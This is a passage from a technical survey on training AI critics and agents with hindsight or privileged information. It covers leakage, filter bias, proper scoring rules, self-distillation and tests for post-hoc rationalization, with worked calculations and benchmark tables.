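Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with one part of RTI removed at a time. They tested each version on two benchmarks, Navigation (150 route-planning tasks on a real map service) and Telecom (114 customer-service tasks). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt (pass@1).

| Training method | Navigation | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| RTI in full | 57.33 | 61.40 |
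| RTI without the token weights | 55.33 | 60.53 |
| RTI without the perplexity limit | 50.00 | 54.39 |
| RTI without the verifier | 26.00 | 38.60 |
| GRPO | 35.33 | 36.84 |
| No further training | 22.67 | 36.84 |

The verifier adds 31 points on Navigation and 23 on Telecom. Without it, RTI does worse than plain GRPO on Navigation and loses nearly all its advantage on Telecom. Unchecked corrections based on privileged information can therefore do more harm than good. The perplexity limit adds about seven points on each benchmark, but with so few test tasks, this smaller gain is less certain than the verifier's.

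Chen and colleagues attribute the drop without the verifier to corrections that leak information or are "otherwise unlearnable", but their experiment doesn't separate the two. On Telecom, the verifier rejected 3,573 of 8,739 corrections (40.9 per cent), but these include corrections with invented tool results, wrong arguments or pointless changes as well as those with leaks. Comparing the full verifier with one that ignores leaks but still rejects the other faults would isolate the effect of leakage.

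The results also concern a policy, which learns from rewards and can make up for some bad examples through its own attempts. A critic that only imitates its targets can't correct itself this way, so leaks might harm it more. But leaked thinking would not directly change which action the critic has to judge, whereas a leaked correction can lead a policy to actions it could never have found alone.

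As RTI's policy trained on Navigation, it succeeded more often before any correction and assigned higher probability to the accepted corrections. On a set of 20 hard tasks, the policy model worked better as its own corrector than a much larger model did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger model's corrections were too far from what the policy would have written. In NLAC, however, a frozen copy of the model would be a safer verifier, because the model in training gradually loses its ability to follow instructions.

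### Testing whether the reasoning helps

*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* describes a filter that tests whether a text is useful. The method, called Hindsight Hierarchies, is for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No experiments have evaluated it yet, so only its logic can be assessed.

A model is given a known proof and writes four candidate descriptions of the idea behind it, each consisting of a detailed plan and a shorter summary. The same model then tries to prove the theorem with each candidate in its prompt, but without the known proof. If it finds a proof of $k$ steps, the candidate scores $1 + 1/k$. If it finds none within the search limit, the candidate scores 0. The score drops by 0.001 for each character by which the summary exceeds half the length of the plan. The candidate with the highest score enters the training set if it scores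 at least 0.5. If no candidate qualifies, the theorem goes into a queue for another try.

An idea that contains the answer would pass easily. Suppose the known proof has four steps and the plan lists them, followed by a short summary. A solver that copies the steps succeeds, and the candidate scores $1 + 1/4 = 1.25$ with no deduction. The deduction depends only on length, so it doesn't discourage copying. An idea that doesn't contain the answer but leads the solver to a six-step proof scores only about 1.17, so the filter would select the one that was copied.

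A useless idea can also pass, because a solver that can prove the theorem unaided will succeed whatever the idea is. The paper acknowledges that a high score doesn't prove that the idea helped. Developers could measure the idea's effect by having the solver also attempt the theorem without it. The software already has an option for this, with the prompt "No proof idea provided", but only for use after training.

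For a critic, a usefulness test and a perplexity limit would complement each other. The usefulness test favours thinking that contains information that improves a forecast, whether that thinking is a leak or a good argument. The perplexity limit penalises text that a model would be unlikely to write from the state alone. Together they would favour informative reasoning that the critic could plausibly produce without seeing the outcome. Some leaks about simple outcomes would still get through, because "I believe the tool will refuse" is informative and a critic that is guessing is also quite likely to write it.

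### How a filter can hide failures

A policy needs examples of good actions and can usually be trained without the examples a filter rejects. A critic also has to learn how often each outcome occurs, and it learns this from the mix of training targets. A filter that rejects more targets after one outcome than after another changes that mix.

In the example of the order that may have shipped, 700 of 1,000 similar tool calls succeed and 300 fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter rejects 20 per cent of the targets written after a success and 60 per cent of those written after a failure.

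| Tool's reply | Targets before filtering | Rejected | Targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 700 | 140 | 560 |
| Failure | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Failure rate | 30% | | 17.6% |

Even if every remaining target is free of leaks, the critic learns that such calls fail 17.6 per cent of the time instead of 30 per cent. In general, if $f$ is the true failure rate, and $k_F$ and $k_S$ are the shares of failures and successes that the filter keeps, the failure rate $f'$ in the filtered data follows from

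$$\frac{f'}{1-f'} = \frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{k_F}{k_S}.$$

Here this gives $\frac{3}{7} \times \frac{0.4}{0.8} = \frac{3}{14}$, or 3 failures in every 17 targets. Only the ratio of the two shares matters, so a filter that rejected 60 per cent of both kinds would discard more data but leave the failure rate at 30 per cent.

When most calls succeed, filters will probably reject a larger share of the reasoning that predicts failure. The conversation usually offers more support for predicting success, so a verifier will more often find a predicted failure unjustified. A perplexity limit is also more likely to reject reasoning with an unexpected conclusion. And a writer probably relies more on the reply when it is surprising, as Hossain and colleagues' results in mathematics suggest.

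The error can change the critic's advice. Suppose a failed call carries a penalty of 5 and looking up the order first carries a penalty of 1. Making the call at once has an expected penalty of $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$, so the agent should look up the order. A critic that has learned the lower failure rate estimates the penalty at only $0.176 \times 5 = 0.88$ and advises against the lookup. Normann and colleagues went further and kept only successful runs. This makes sense for teaching an agent what to do, but a critic trained on such data would have no failures to learn from.

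One remedy is to generate a new text whenever the filter rejects one. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) do this in *Post-Reasoning*, where they train models to justify an answer after giving it. They discard justifications that leak assumptions about the target or are too short (under 20 words, for example), then generate replacements. In the tool-call example, if each new text had the same chance of passing as the first, five tries would bring the failure rate back up to 28.3 per cent. But honest reasoning can't establish that this particular call will fail, so the tries may continue until the model produces a leak that the filter doesn't recognise.

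Another remedy is to give the surviving targets more weight. If each failure counts 2.5 times and each success 1.25 times, the totals return to 300 and 700. This works if the surviving failures are typical, but they may be the predictable ones, such as orders placed two weeks ago. The critic would then train on too many predictable failures and still too few surprising ones.

Developers could also keep every evaluation and delete only the thinking that fails the filter, if the model accepts an empty thinking section. The whole training set would then have the correct failure rate, but the rate among targets with thinking would still be 17.6 per cent. A critic that always thinks before it answers would learn that lower rate.

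The bias disappears if the filter is equally likely to keep a target whatever the tool replied. This is hard to arrange when the writer has read the reply, because the reply influences the text that the filter checks.

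## Reasoning before the outcome is revealed

Developers can have the critic write its thinking before it sees the tool's reply, instead of repairing or filtering the thinking afterward. The critic then works from the same input it will have in use, which is the conversation so far and the proposed action. This prevents both open and hidden leakage, because the outcome can't influence what the critic writes.

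Training must still use the outcome somewhere, because if a critic only imitates its own texts, the average update is zero. The same cancellation explains why subtracting a scalar critic's estimate from the reward leaves the average policy update unchanged.

Developers can use the outcome to choose which texts the critic imitates or to score the critic's forecasts. They can also include the outcome in the input to a second copy of the model, which grades the text word by word.

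### Keeping the predictions that came true

The simplest approach is to have the critic predict the result and train it only on the correct predictions. STaR's unhinted attempts work this way, which is reasonable for questions with fixed answers. When the result depends partly on chance, keeping only the correct predictions makes the critic overconfident.

Take the order that may have shipped, where the tool makes the change 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the critic is already as good as it can be and predicts success in 70 per cent of its samples. In 1,000 such calls, 700 succeed, and the critic predicts 490 of them. Another 300 fail, and it predicts 90 of those. The training set therefore holds 580 examples, of which

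$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.7}{0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 84.5\%$$

are successes. A critic that imitates them will predict success too often, although every example is free of leaks. If the developer repeats the procedure with the new critic, the share rises to 92.7 per cent and then to 96.7 per cent. Each round multiplies the odds of predicting success by 7/3, so the critic moves towards certainty.

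The 90 correctly predicted failures are also poor training examples, because they were lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are common when the outcome is yes or no. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) mostly avoid yes-or-no questions when training models to forecast news events, because a model has a 50 per cent chance of being right even with bad reasoning.

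Sampling until a prediction matches the result removes the bias. Every call then contributes one example, so 70 per cent of the examples are successes. The selection can also improve the reasoning in those examples. If old orders are more likely to have shipped, reasoning that considers the order's age will predict failure more often when the call fails, so more of the examples will contain it. But if the critic gives an outcome a 1 per cent chance, it takes 100 attempts on average to get a matching prediction.

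Stating probabilities reduces the bias from selection but doesn't eliminate it. According to Chandak and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned a model on reasoning that led to better Brier scores than a prediction market's consensus. Suppose the market's probability of 70 per cent is correct, and the model forecasts 60 or 80 per cent equally often. The higher forecast beats the market whenever the event happens, and the lower one whenever it doesn't. Without further precautions, the selected forecasts average $0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 60 = 74$ per cent rather than 70.

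### Scoring a stated probability

The selection bias disappears if the developer keeps every forecast and uses the outcome only to score it. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and a result into a number. The rule is proper if, on average, no statement scores better than the true probability. The Brier score has this property. If a call succeeds with probability $p$ and the critic states $q$, the expected penalty is

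$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term comes from chance, and no critic can reduce it. The first term is zero only when $q = p$, so a critic does best by reporting its honest estimate of $p$, even though no single result reveals $p$.

Many plausible rules lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between $q$ and the result, its expected value is $p + q(1-2p)$. For $p = 0.7$, this falls steadily as $q$ rises, so the critic does best by reporting $q = 1$.

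In reinforcement learning, the critic writes several chains of thought about the same call, each ending in a probability of success, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A chain ending in 90 per cent has a squared-error penalty 0.08 lower than one ending in 70 per cent if the call succeeds, but 0.32 higher if it fails. If 70 per cent of such calls succeed, the 70 per cent chain has the lower average penalty, 0.21 against 0.25. The reply to the call affects training only through the score, and the critic never reads it.

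Chandak and colleagues apply this idea to open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date. The model gives its best guess and a probability $q$ that the guess is right. It scores $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. If the guess has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p\,(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2,$$

which is highest when the model picks the likeliest answer and states its true chance.

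This reward discouraged guessing. An answer with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, and the trained model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 per cent of samples. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a further point for every right answer. The extra point doesn't depend on $q$, so reporting confidence honestly is still optimal, but the 10 per cent guess now earns 0.11 on average. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 per cent of samples, and accuracy improved. A model rewarded for accuracy alone was so badly calibrated that it would have scored better by always stating zero confidence.

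Blind reasoning also requires an input that doesn't reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues had one model write questions from news articles and another check them. Despite instructions to avoid leaks, over 40 per cent of the questions selected at that stage contained the answer. The checking model replaced the revealing details with general wording, which fixed about 90 per cent of these cases, and a text search removed the rest. Training Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse. Training on 30,000 questions without the leaks improved them, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved them more.

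They also supplied only background articles from at least a month before each question's resolution date. They took these from fixed monthly archives because publishers update online articles after the event. Customer-service logs need similar care because, if the shop's system overwrites an order's status, a record retrieved later may show the change that the critic is supposed to predict.

The final training set had about 52,000 open-ended questions, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but slightly less accurate than some other large models. In a smaller experiment, training only on yes-or-no questions barely improved the score on open-ended ones (from −0.009 to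 0.004). Training on open-ended questions raised it to 0.086 but didn't help on Metaculus questions.

This method could train a critic to state the chance that Sofia's exchange will go through, or to make short predictions, such as which item she will ask about next. It's less suited to NLAC's "Future" field, which holds several sentences, or to advice on improving an action. Chandak and colleagues leave out long forecasts because it's unclear how to grade them.

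### Giving more weight to surprising results

A blind prediction can also help train the policy. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompt the model that has just acted to judge its action before anyone scores it. The model predicts success, failure or "unsure" from the situation and the action alone. If it wrongly predicts success or failure, that attempt counts $1+\alpha$ times as much in the policy's training, where $\alpha$ is usually 1. No loss trains the predictions directly, but they change during training because the same network produces both the actions and the predictions.

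They tested this on single-step science and tool-use tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, with SDPO, a self-distillation method, as the baseline. One control gave the extra weight to random attempts, and another gave it to every failure. The table shows how often the model was wrong when it predicted success, averaged over the last five training steps.

| Training method | Science questions (%) | Tool use (%) |
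|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Extra weight for random attempts | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| Extra weight for all failures | 25.0 | 39.3 |
| Prospective Hindsight, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 20.9 | 36.2 |
| Prospective Hindsight, $\alpha = 1$ | 23.9 | 33.6 |
| Prospective Hindsight, $\alpha = 2$ | 24.9 | 38.2 |

On science questions, most of the improvement comes from weighting failures, which requires no prediction. On tool use, random weighting does as well as Prospective Hindsight with $\alpha = 0.5$. The predictions seem to add something at the best settings, but less than a comparison with SDPO alone would suggest.

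On a multi-turn task, the method with $\alpha = 1$ raised a GRPO-trained agent's average score by 7.2 points and the share of correct predictions from 83.5 to 87.8 per cent. With $\alpha = 2$, the share of predicted successes that failed was lowest, at 2.5 per cent, but only because the model had begun to predict failure almost every time. That share is calculated only from predicted successes, so it doesn't reflect how rarely the model predicts success.

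The method also treats bad luck as an error in judgement. If a call succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the best single prediction is "success", which will be wrong in 30 per cent of cases. The method gives those cases extra weight even though the model made no mistake. A proper scoring rule handles this better, because a critic that states 70 per cent already gets the best expected score.

### A teacher that has read the reply

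A score gives the critic one number for a whole chain of thought, whereas on-policy self-distillation, the method that produced the invented reference solutions described earlier, gives feedback on every token. The student writes without seeing the answer. The teacher is a copy that has seen the answer, and it writes nothing but supplies probabilities for every possible next token.

The student therefore writes without seeing the outcome, but its training signal comes from a teacher that has seen it. Suppose the student has written "the tool will probably" and the teacher has read that the order had shipped. The teacher gives "fail" a high probability, and the update makes the student more likely to write "fail" there. The update covers the whole vocabulary, so it can also make the student more likely to use words it didn't write, including references to an answer it was never shown.

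For a token $y_t$ that the student did write, the signal is roughly

$$\log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, \text{answer}, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the question. It is positive if knowing the answer makes the token more likely. As Robert and Qader explain, this favours words that follow from the answer and penalises words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a model that knows the answer has less use for. A critic that hasn't seen the reply still needs them.

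Chance events add a further problem, whose size depends on how training measures the gap between the two models. Suppose the teacher gives 99 per cent to whichever word matches the reply, "succeed" or "fail". The forward divergence, which the original version of the method uses, averages the teacher's probabilities, so the student learns to write "succeed" $0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \approx 70$ per cent of the time. The reverse divergence averages the log-odds instead:

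$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = 0.7\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.3\log\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 1.84,$$

which gives $q \approx 86$ per cent. With a teacher that is 99.9 per cent sure, $q$ rises to 94 per cent. A critic trained this way would be overconfident even if the teacher had seen a perfectly representative set of replies.

Penaloza and colleagues compared blind and informed writing. In their version of on-policy self-distillation, the student writes without the privileged information and learns from both the task reward and the reverse divergence. In their main method, π-Distill, the teacher writes with the privileged information in its prompt, and the student can learn from that text. On 115 retail tasks from tau-bench, Qwen3-8B succeeded 23.9 per cent of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning, 27.3 per cent after self-distillation and between 29.7 and 31.1 per cent after π-Distill. Informed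 writing did slightly better with this model. For Qwen3-4B, self-distillation scored 23.1 per cent and π-Distill between 22.5 and 25.3 per cent.

They also measured how often the text openly mentioned the privileged information, by searching for words such as "secret" and "hint". The share of the teacher's attempts containing such a word rose during training for every type of information they tried. Penalising these words reduced the share slightly and didn't affect task performance. When the student worked without the information, the share did not rise meaningfully over 300 training steps.

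This is more encouraging than the findings of Yang and colleagues, whose student referred more and more to a reference solution it didn't have. One possible reason is that Penaloza and colleagues also reward the model for completing tasks. But their word search covers only ten words and phrases, so it would miss a student that acted on a customer's details before hearing them. They also don't report leakage separately for the blind version.

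### When knowing the answer helps the teacher

Self-distillation often improves results, but several 2026 studies question whether the answer causes the improvement. All of them concern models that solve problems, mostly in mathematics, rather than critics that predict outcomes.

In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) gave some teachers the correct solution to a problem and others the solution to a different problem. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 35.6 per cent on four mathematics tests when answering without a chain of thought. It averaged 59.5 per cent after training with the correct solutions and 67.6 per cent after training with solutions to different problems. When the teacher graded the student's answers in thinking mode, the student reached 59.4 per cent if the teacher had the correct solutions and 60.3 per cent if it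 had no solutions.

The student didn't need the content of the solutions to improve. Its predictions moved mainly towards those the original model makes in thinking mode, so the training may largely have brought out an ability the model already had. Qwen models are also unusually easy to improve. Robert and Qader point out that even a random training signal can raise these models' scores, an effect other researchers did not find in Llama or OLMo models.

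Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more systematic in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* They prepared six versions of the information for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a complete chain of thought, and compared teachers given each version with a teacher given none. The teacher was in thinking mode, while the student wrote short, direct answers during training and used thinking only when tested. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points without extra information and 3.1 points with a polished solution, but the 1.3-point difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing six versions. With SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, the complete chain of thought added 2 points halfway through training, but by the end the trained model scored below the untrained one with every version tested.

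When the student wrote long chains of thought during training, both models instead did worse than before training, even with the same problems and the same information. Critics like NLAC's QwQ-32B, which always think at length, may have the same problem. Robert and Qader cite Kaur and colleagues, who similarly found that privileged information lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17 per cent in relative terms, although it helped models without special reasoning training.

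Kaur and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of words that signal checking. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that the teacher discouraged these words in both settings, including the one where the student improved, so this loss can't be the whole explanation. Reducing the training pressure on these words barely changed how often the student used them. The teacher's effect on correct and incorrect responses may be more informative. A teacher with the complete chain of thought raised the probability of correct responses more than that of incorrect ones on short answers, but favoured incorrect ones on long chains of thought. These results aren't fully comparable, however, because the training loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which is a whole short answer but only the opening of a long chain of thought.

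The kind of information matters too. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions with hints that named a method, described how to view the problem, or gave only the problem's category. Its scores are averages over three mathematics competitions, using the best checkpoint for each.

| What the teacher saw | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
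| No training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Method | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| View of the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

Hints did better than full solutions for the two larger models but not for the smallest. The differences are small, and choosing the best checkpoint favours those that scored well by chance. However, when Tian and colleagues repeated the larger models' training with three random seeds, the view and category hints still did better on average. The hints rarely leaked the answer. In a check of 1,200 problems, 1.42 per cent of the method hints revealed it indirectly, and none copied it. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote the hints, the figure rose to 4.17 per cent.

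There is better evidence that information about specific mistakes helps. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which the teacher saw a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. This method scored 5.27 points higher than giving the teacher the reference solution. The critique mostly changes the teacher's probabilities where the student made mistakes, while the full solution also changes them where the student was right.

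Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student could infer it from the information available when it is used. By this standard, a teacher for Sofia's critic could safely see a reminder that the shop accepts only one item change per order, because the rule is in the critic's input. The fact that another customer's order has shipped would not meet the standard if nothing in the conversation reveals it. A hint such as "check whether both items are in the same order" is harder to classify. The critic could generate it unaided, but if a model chose the hint after reading the refusal, the choice reflects knowledge of the outcome.

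Developers can also reduce the answer's influence instead of removing it. AR-OPD, another method that Robert and Qader review, compares a teacher given the whole solution with one given only the first half of the reasoning and no answer. It takes the second teacher's probabilities and adds 60 per cent of the difference between the first teacher's probabilities and the second's. This cut the student's use of shortcuts by more than 20 per cent.

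### Why developers use hindsight at all

A practical disadvantage of blind reasoning is that the critic learns slowly from rare or noisy outcomes. Suppose only 2 per cent of tool calls fail. A critic that always states a 2 per cent chance of failure has an average Brier penalty of $0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0196$. Foreseeing every failure would therefore reduce the penalty by less than 0.02 per call, and a developer sees only 20 failures in every 1,000 calls.

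Noise is a problem even when both results are common. If a call succeeds 70 per cent of the time, stating 70 per cent scores only 0.01 better on average than stating 60 per cent. This difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09 from call to call, so it takes roughly 340 similar calls for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

When predictions are open-ended, the critic may never produce the correct one. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of naming what went wrong, all eight attempts will miss 66 per cent of the time. A reward for correct predictions then treats them all the same, even if some were closer than others. A writer that has read the reply can describe the failure at once, and every token it writes becomes part of the training target.

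Reinforcement learning can take much more computation than training a model to imitate written reasoning. Chandak and colleagues spent about 1,000 GPU-hours on their final reinforcement-learning run and about 40 on fine-tuning the same model to imitate reasoning. The two runs used different amounts of data, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Grok-3-mini wrote the reasoning without knowing the outcomes, because it was forecasting events that happened after its training data ended. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy and much better calibration than reinforcement learning alone, but a slightly lower Brier score. A critic could start in the same way, by imitating a stronger model that hasn't seen the outcomes.

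According to Robert and Qader, the original version of self-distillation needs one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO typically uses eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. At an equal budget, however, each self-distillation training step takes about twice as long, so the method saves time only if it needs fewer steps.

STaR compromises by letting the model try without the answer first and providing it only if the model gets the answer wrong. A critic trained this way would do most of its reasoning without knowing the outcome, and would use hindsight only for outcomes it failed to predict. Those would mostly be surprising outcomes, so the leaks would be concentrated in examples about failed calls. The critic would then learn to reason carefully about calls that usually work, but to be certain, without explaining why, about the failures it most needs to anticipate.

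## What remains when the wording is clean

Rewriting and filtering mostly act on a text's wording, so they can miss hidden leakage. A developer with many examples can check for it statistically by testing whether the thinking helps predict the reply.

### The information test

Suppose a model writes its thinking $z$ from the state $s$ and the action $a$ alone. The reply $o$ can't influence the text, so $P(z \mid s,a,o) = P(z \mid s,a)$. By Bayes' rule,

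$$P(o \mid s,a,z) = P(o \mid s,a)\,\frac{P(z \mid s,a,o)}{P(z \mid s,a)} = P(o \mid s,a).$$

Someone who already knows the state, the action and the true odds therefore learns nothing about the reply from the thinking. The conditional mutual information measures this in bits:

$$I(Z;O \mid S,A) = H(O \mid S,A) - H(O \mid S,A,Z).$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about the reply, measured before and after reading the thinking. The difference is zero if the thinking was written without the reply, and above zero only if the reply influenced the text.

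In the example of the order that may have shipped, the tool succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so the uncertainty beforehand is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}.$$

If the expectation stated in the thinking always matches the true result, reading it leaves no uncertainty about that result. The thinking then carries the full 0.88 bits, as much as "the tool succeeded" or "the tool failed" would. An expectation that was always wrong would also carry 0.88 bits, because a reader could reverse it.

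The choice of evidence can also carry information about the outcome. Suppose the customer placed the order two weeks ago, and the writer mentions this after 60 per cent of errors but only 20 per cent of successes. Although the statement is true and comes from the conversation, a reader who sees it can raise the probability of error from 30 to 56 per cent. On average, the choice to mention or omit the date carries about 0.11 bits of information about the outcome. This leak can be detected only by comparing many examples.

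Selection can create the same dependence. Blind predictions carry no information about the reply, but if a developer keeps only those that came true, every remaining prediction matches its reply. In the earlier example, where successes made up 84.5 per cent of the predictions kept, the text would carry 0.62 bits of information about the reply.

### Why a gain in prediction can mislead

Nobody knows the true odds for a real conversation, so the developer has to train a predictor and check whether the thinking improves its predictions. A weak predictor may improve even if the thinking contains no hindsight. For example, it might not account for the shop's once-only rule until the thinking mentions it.

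The remedy is to compare the thinking with blind thinking, which the same model writes without access to the reply. The developer measures how much each kind helps the same predictor on new conversations. Suppose the predictor's average loss is 0.95 bits from the state and action alone, 0.91 with blind thinking, and 0.60 with informed thinking, which is written with access to the reply. Blind thinking then lowers the loss by 0.04 bits and informed thinking lowers it by 0.35. The difference of 0.31 bits probably comes from leakage.

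Some of that excess could still come from better reasoning, since a writer who knows that a call failed may look harder and find a rule that a writer who didn't know would miss. In this invented example the true odds are known, and they imply that no text can bring the average loss below 0.88 bits without leaking the outcome. A loss of 0.60 therefore proves a leak here, but in real conversations the limit is unknown.

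The test also assumes that the thinking shouldn't include the outcome, which is not always true. Hong and colleagues designed NLAC's critic to sample futures, so the "Future" field in its training targets has to include the reply. If the critic picks its scenario while thinking, the thinking in the targets has to include the reply too.

The better check for a critic of this kind is whether the evidence it cites is real and sufficient. "The tool may refuse, because the customer ordered two weeks ago" cites a fact from the conversation and claims no more than that fact supports. "The tool will refuse, because the customer seems impatient" cites no such fact and claims more than its evidence supports. If the writer produced each sentence only after errors, both would reveal the tool's reply equally well, but a critic could learn something useful only from the sentence about the date.

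### Explanations that restate the answer

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, developed a related test for explanations of answers. They trained one language model to predict the answer $y$ from the question $x$ alone, and another to predict it from the question and an explanation $r$. The explanation's score is the average of

$$\log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p(y \mid x).$$

This is the information a particular kind of model can extract, rather than what an ideal reader could. An explanation that just restates the answer would get a very high score, so Jiang and colleagues trained the explanation-reading model to ignore such clues.

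They first had a small model predict the answer from the explanation alone, and marked the words it relied on most. Another model then rewrote those words to suit each possible answer, so they no longer revealed which answer was correct. Finally, they trained the predictor on all the versions together, penalizing it for relying on anything that worked in only some versions.

The method was tested on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. For a question about Chuck Norris riding a horse, the human-written explanation is that he is a person and people can ride horses.

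| Explanation | Score from an ordinary predictor | Score from a predictor trained to ignore leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied by people | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer reworded as a statement | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 |

The ordinary predictor scores the bare answer more than five times as high as the real facts. After the training against leaks, the facts score three times as high as the bare answer, and adding the answer to them barely changes their score. The score for GPT-4's explanations fell from 0.501 to 0.283, which suggests that much of their apparent value came from revealing the answer. They still scored higher than those of three weaker models, and human judges ranked the four models in the same order.

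The method would need changes before it could test a critic's thinking. The small model reads only the explanation, so it would probably mark "out of stock" as a leak because those words predict failed calls. But if an earlier search in the conversation found the item out of stock, the words are legitimate evidence. The information test avoids this mistake because its predictor also reads the conversation.

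### Telling a model to hide the answer

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies reasoning written backwards from a known answer, and the comparison with blind thinking is central to it. The researchers had a strong model write good answers to 10,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. Qwen3-4B-Thinking then wrote reasoning that led to each answer, and the researchers measured how much that reasoning depended on the answer.

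**Word overlap** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, not counting words already in the question.

**Trajectory dependence** is how much more certain the model is about its next token when it can see the answer. For a question $Q$, an answer $A$ and reasoning $R$ of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

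To save computation, the researchers estimated this from five points in each text.

**Recoverability** measures how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the reasoning, as a fraction of how hard it was to predict from the question alone. It is the closest of these measures to the information test.

The researchers put all three on a scale where 0 is the score of blind thinking and 50 is the median of the four methods they compared.

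| Instructions to the writer | Word overlap | Trajectory dependence | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Explain it without revealing it | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model not to reveal the answer slightly reduced word overlap and recoverability but raised trajectory dependence. A harsher prompt, which warned that the model would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" for any leak, had much the same effect.

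On the original scale, reasoning written without seeing the answer made the answer about 0.3 per cent easier to predict, and reasoning written with the answer in view made it 5.8 per cent easier. The answers were long texts, so no reasoning could make much of their content predictable. Reasoning could much more easily reveal the whole of a tool's reply that is either a success or an error.

The researchers compare the rise in trajectory dependence to what happens when people try not to think of a white bear. To avoid mentioning the answer, the model may have to keep track of it, which would increase the answer's influence on every word.

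There are reasons to doubt this. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory dependence rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, or to 50.4 with threats. An earlier measure also seemed to show that hiding the answer made things worse, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers recalibrated the measure against blind thinking. They did not examine the model's internal activity, which could show whether it tracks the answer. The safer conclusion is that instructions to hide the answer barely reduce how much the reasoning reveals about it. NLAC's correction prompt could have the same weakness.

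### Planning the steps before writing them

The outline in the last row of the table is the researchers' own remedy. The model first lists the reasoning steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as "plan", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and a short description that leaves out the result. An outline might include "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the outline, still with access to the answer. In a stronger version, the researchers first train a large model in this format, then use its reasoning to train other models.

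They trained Qwen3-8B on 100,000 examples of each kind of reasoning. ArenaHard tests open-ended requests, MultiChallenge tests long conversations, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and AIME 2025 tests competition mathematics.

| Reasoning used in training | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Not reported | Not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
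| Explains the answer | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hides the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hides the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Follows an outline | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Follows an outline, from a trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Training on reasoning that hides the answer made the model worse at long conversations than training on reasoning that openly explains it, even though the reasoning that hides the answer had less word overlap. A developer who checked only the wording would have chosen the worse training data for that task. Outlines gave better results on all four benchmarks.

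Every version did far worse than the untrained model on competition mathematics (AIME). The researchers attribute this partly to backward reasoning and partly to the lack of similar problems in the training data. The size of each effect is unknown because they did not run AIME on a model trained on blind reasoning about the same requests. They did make this comparison on ArenaHard with 16,000 examples. Blind reasoning scored 45.2, reasoning that explains the answer scored 44.0, and the two kinds of outline scored 48.2 and 55.1, so seeing the answer can help if the writer uses it well.

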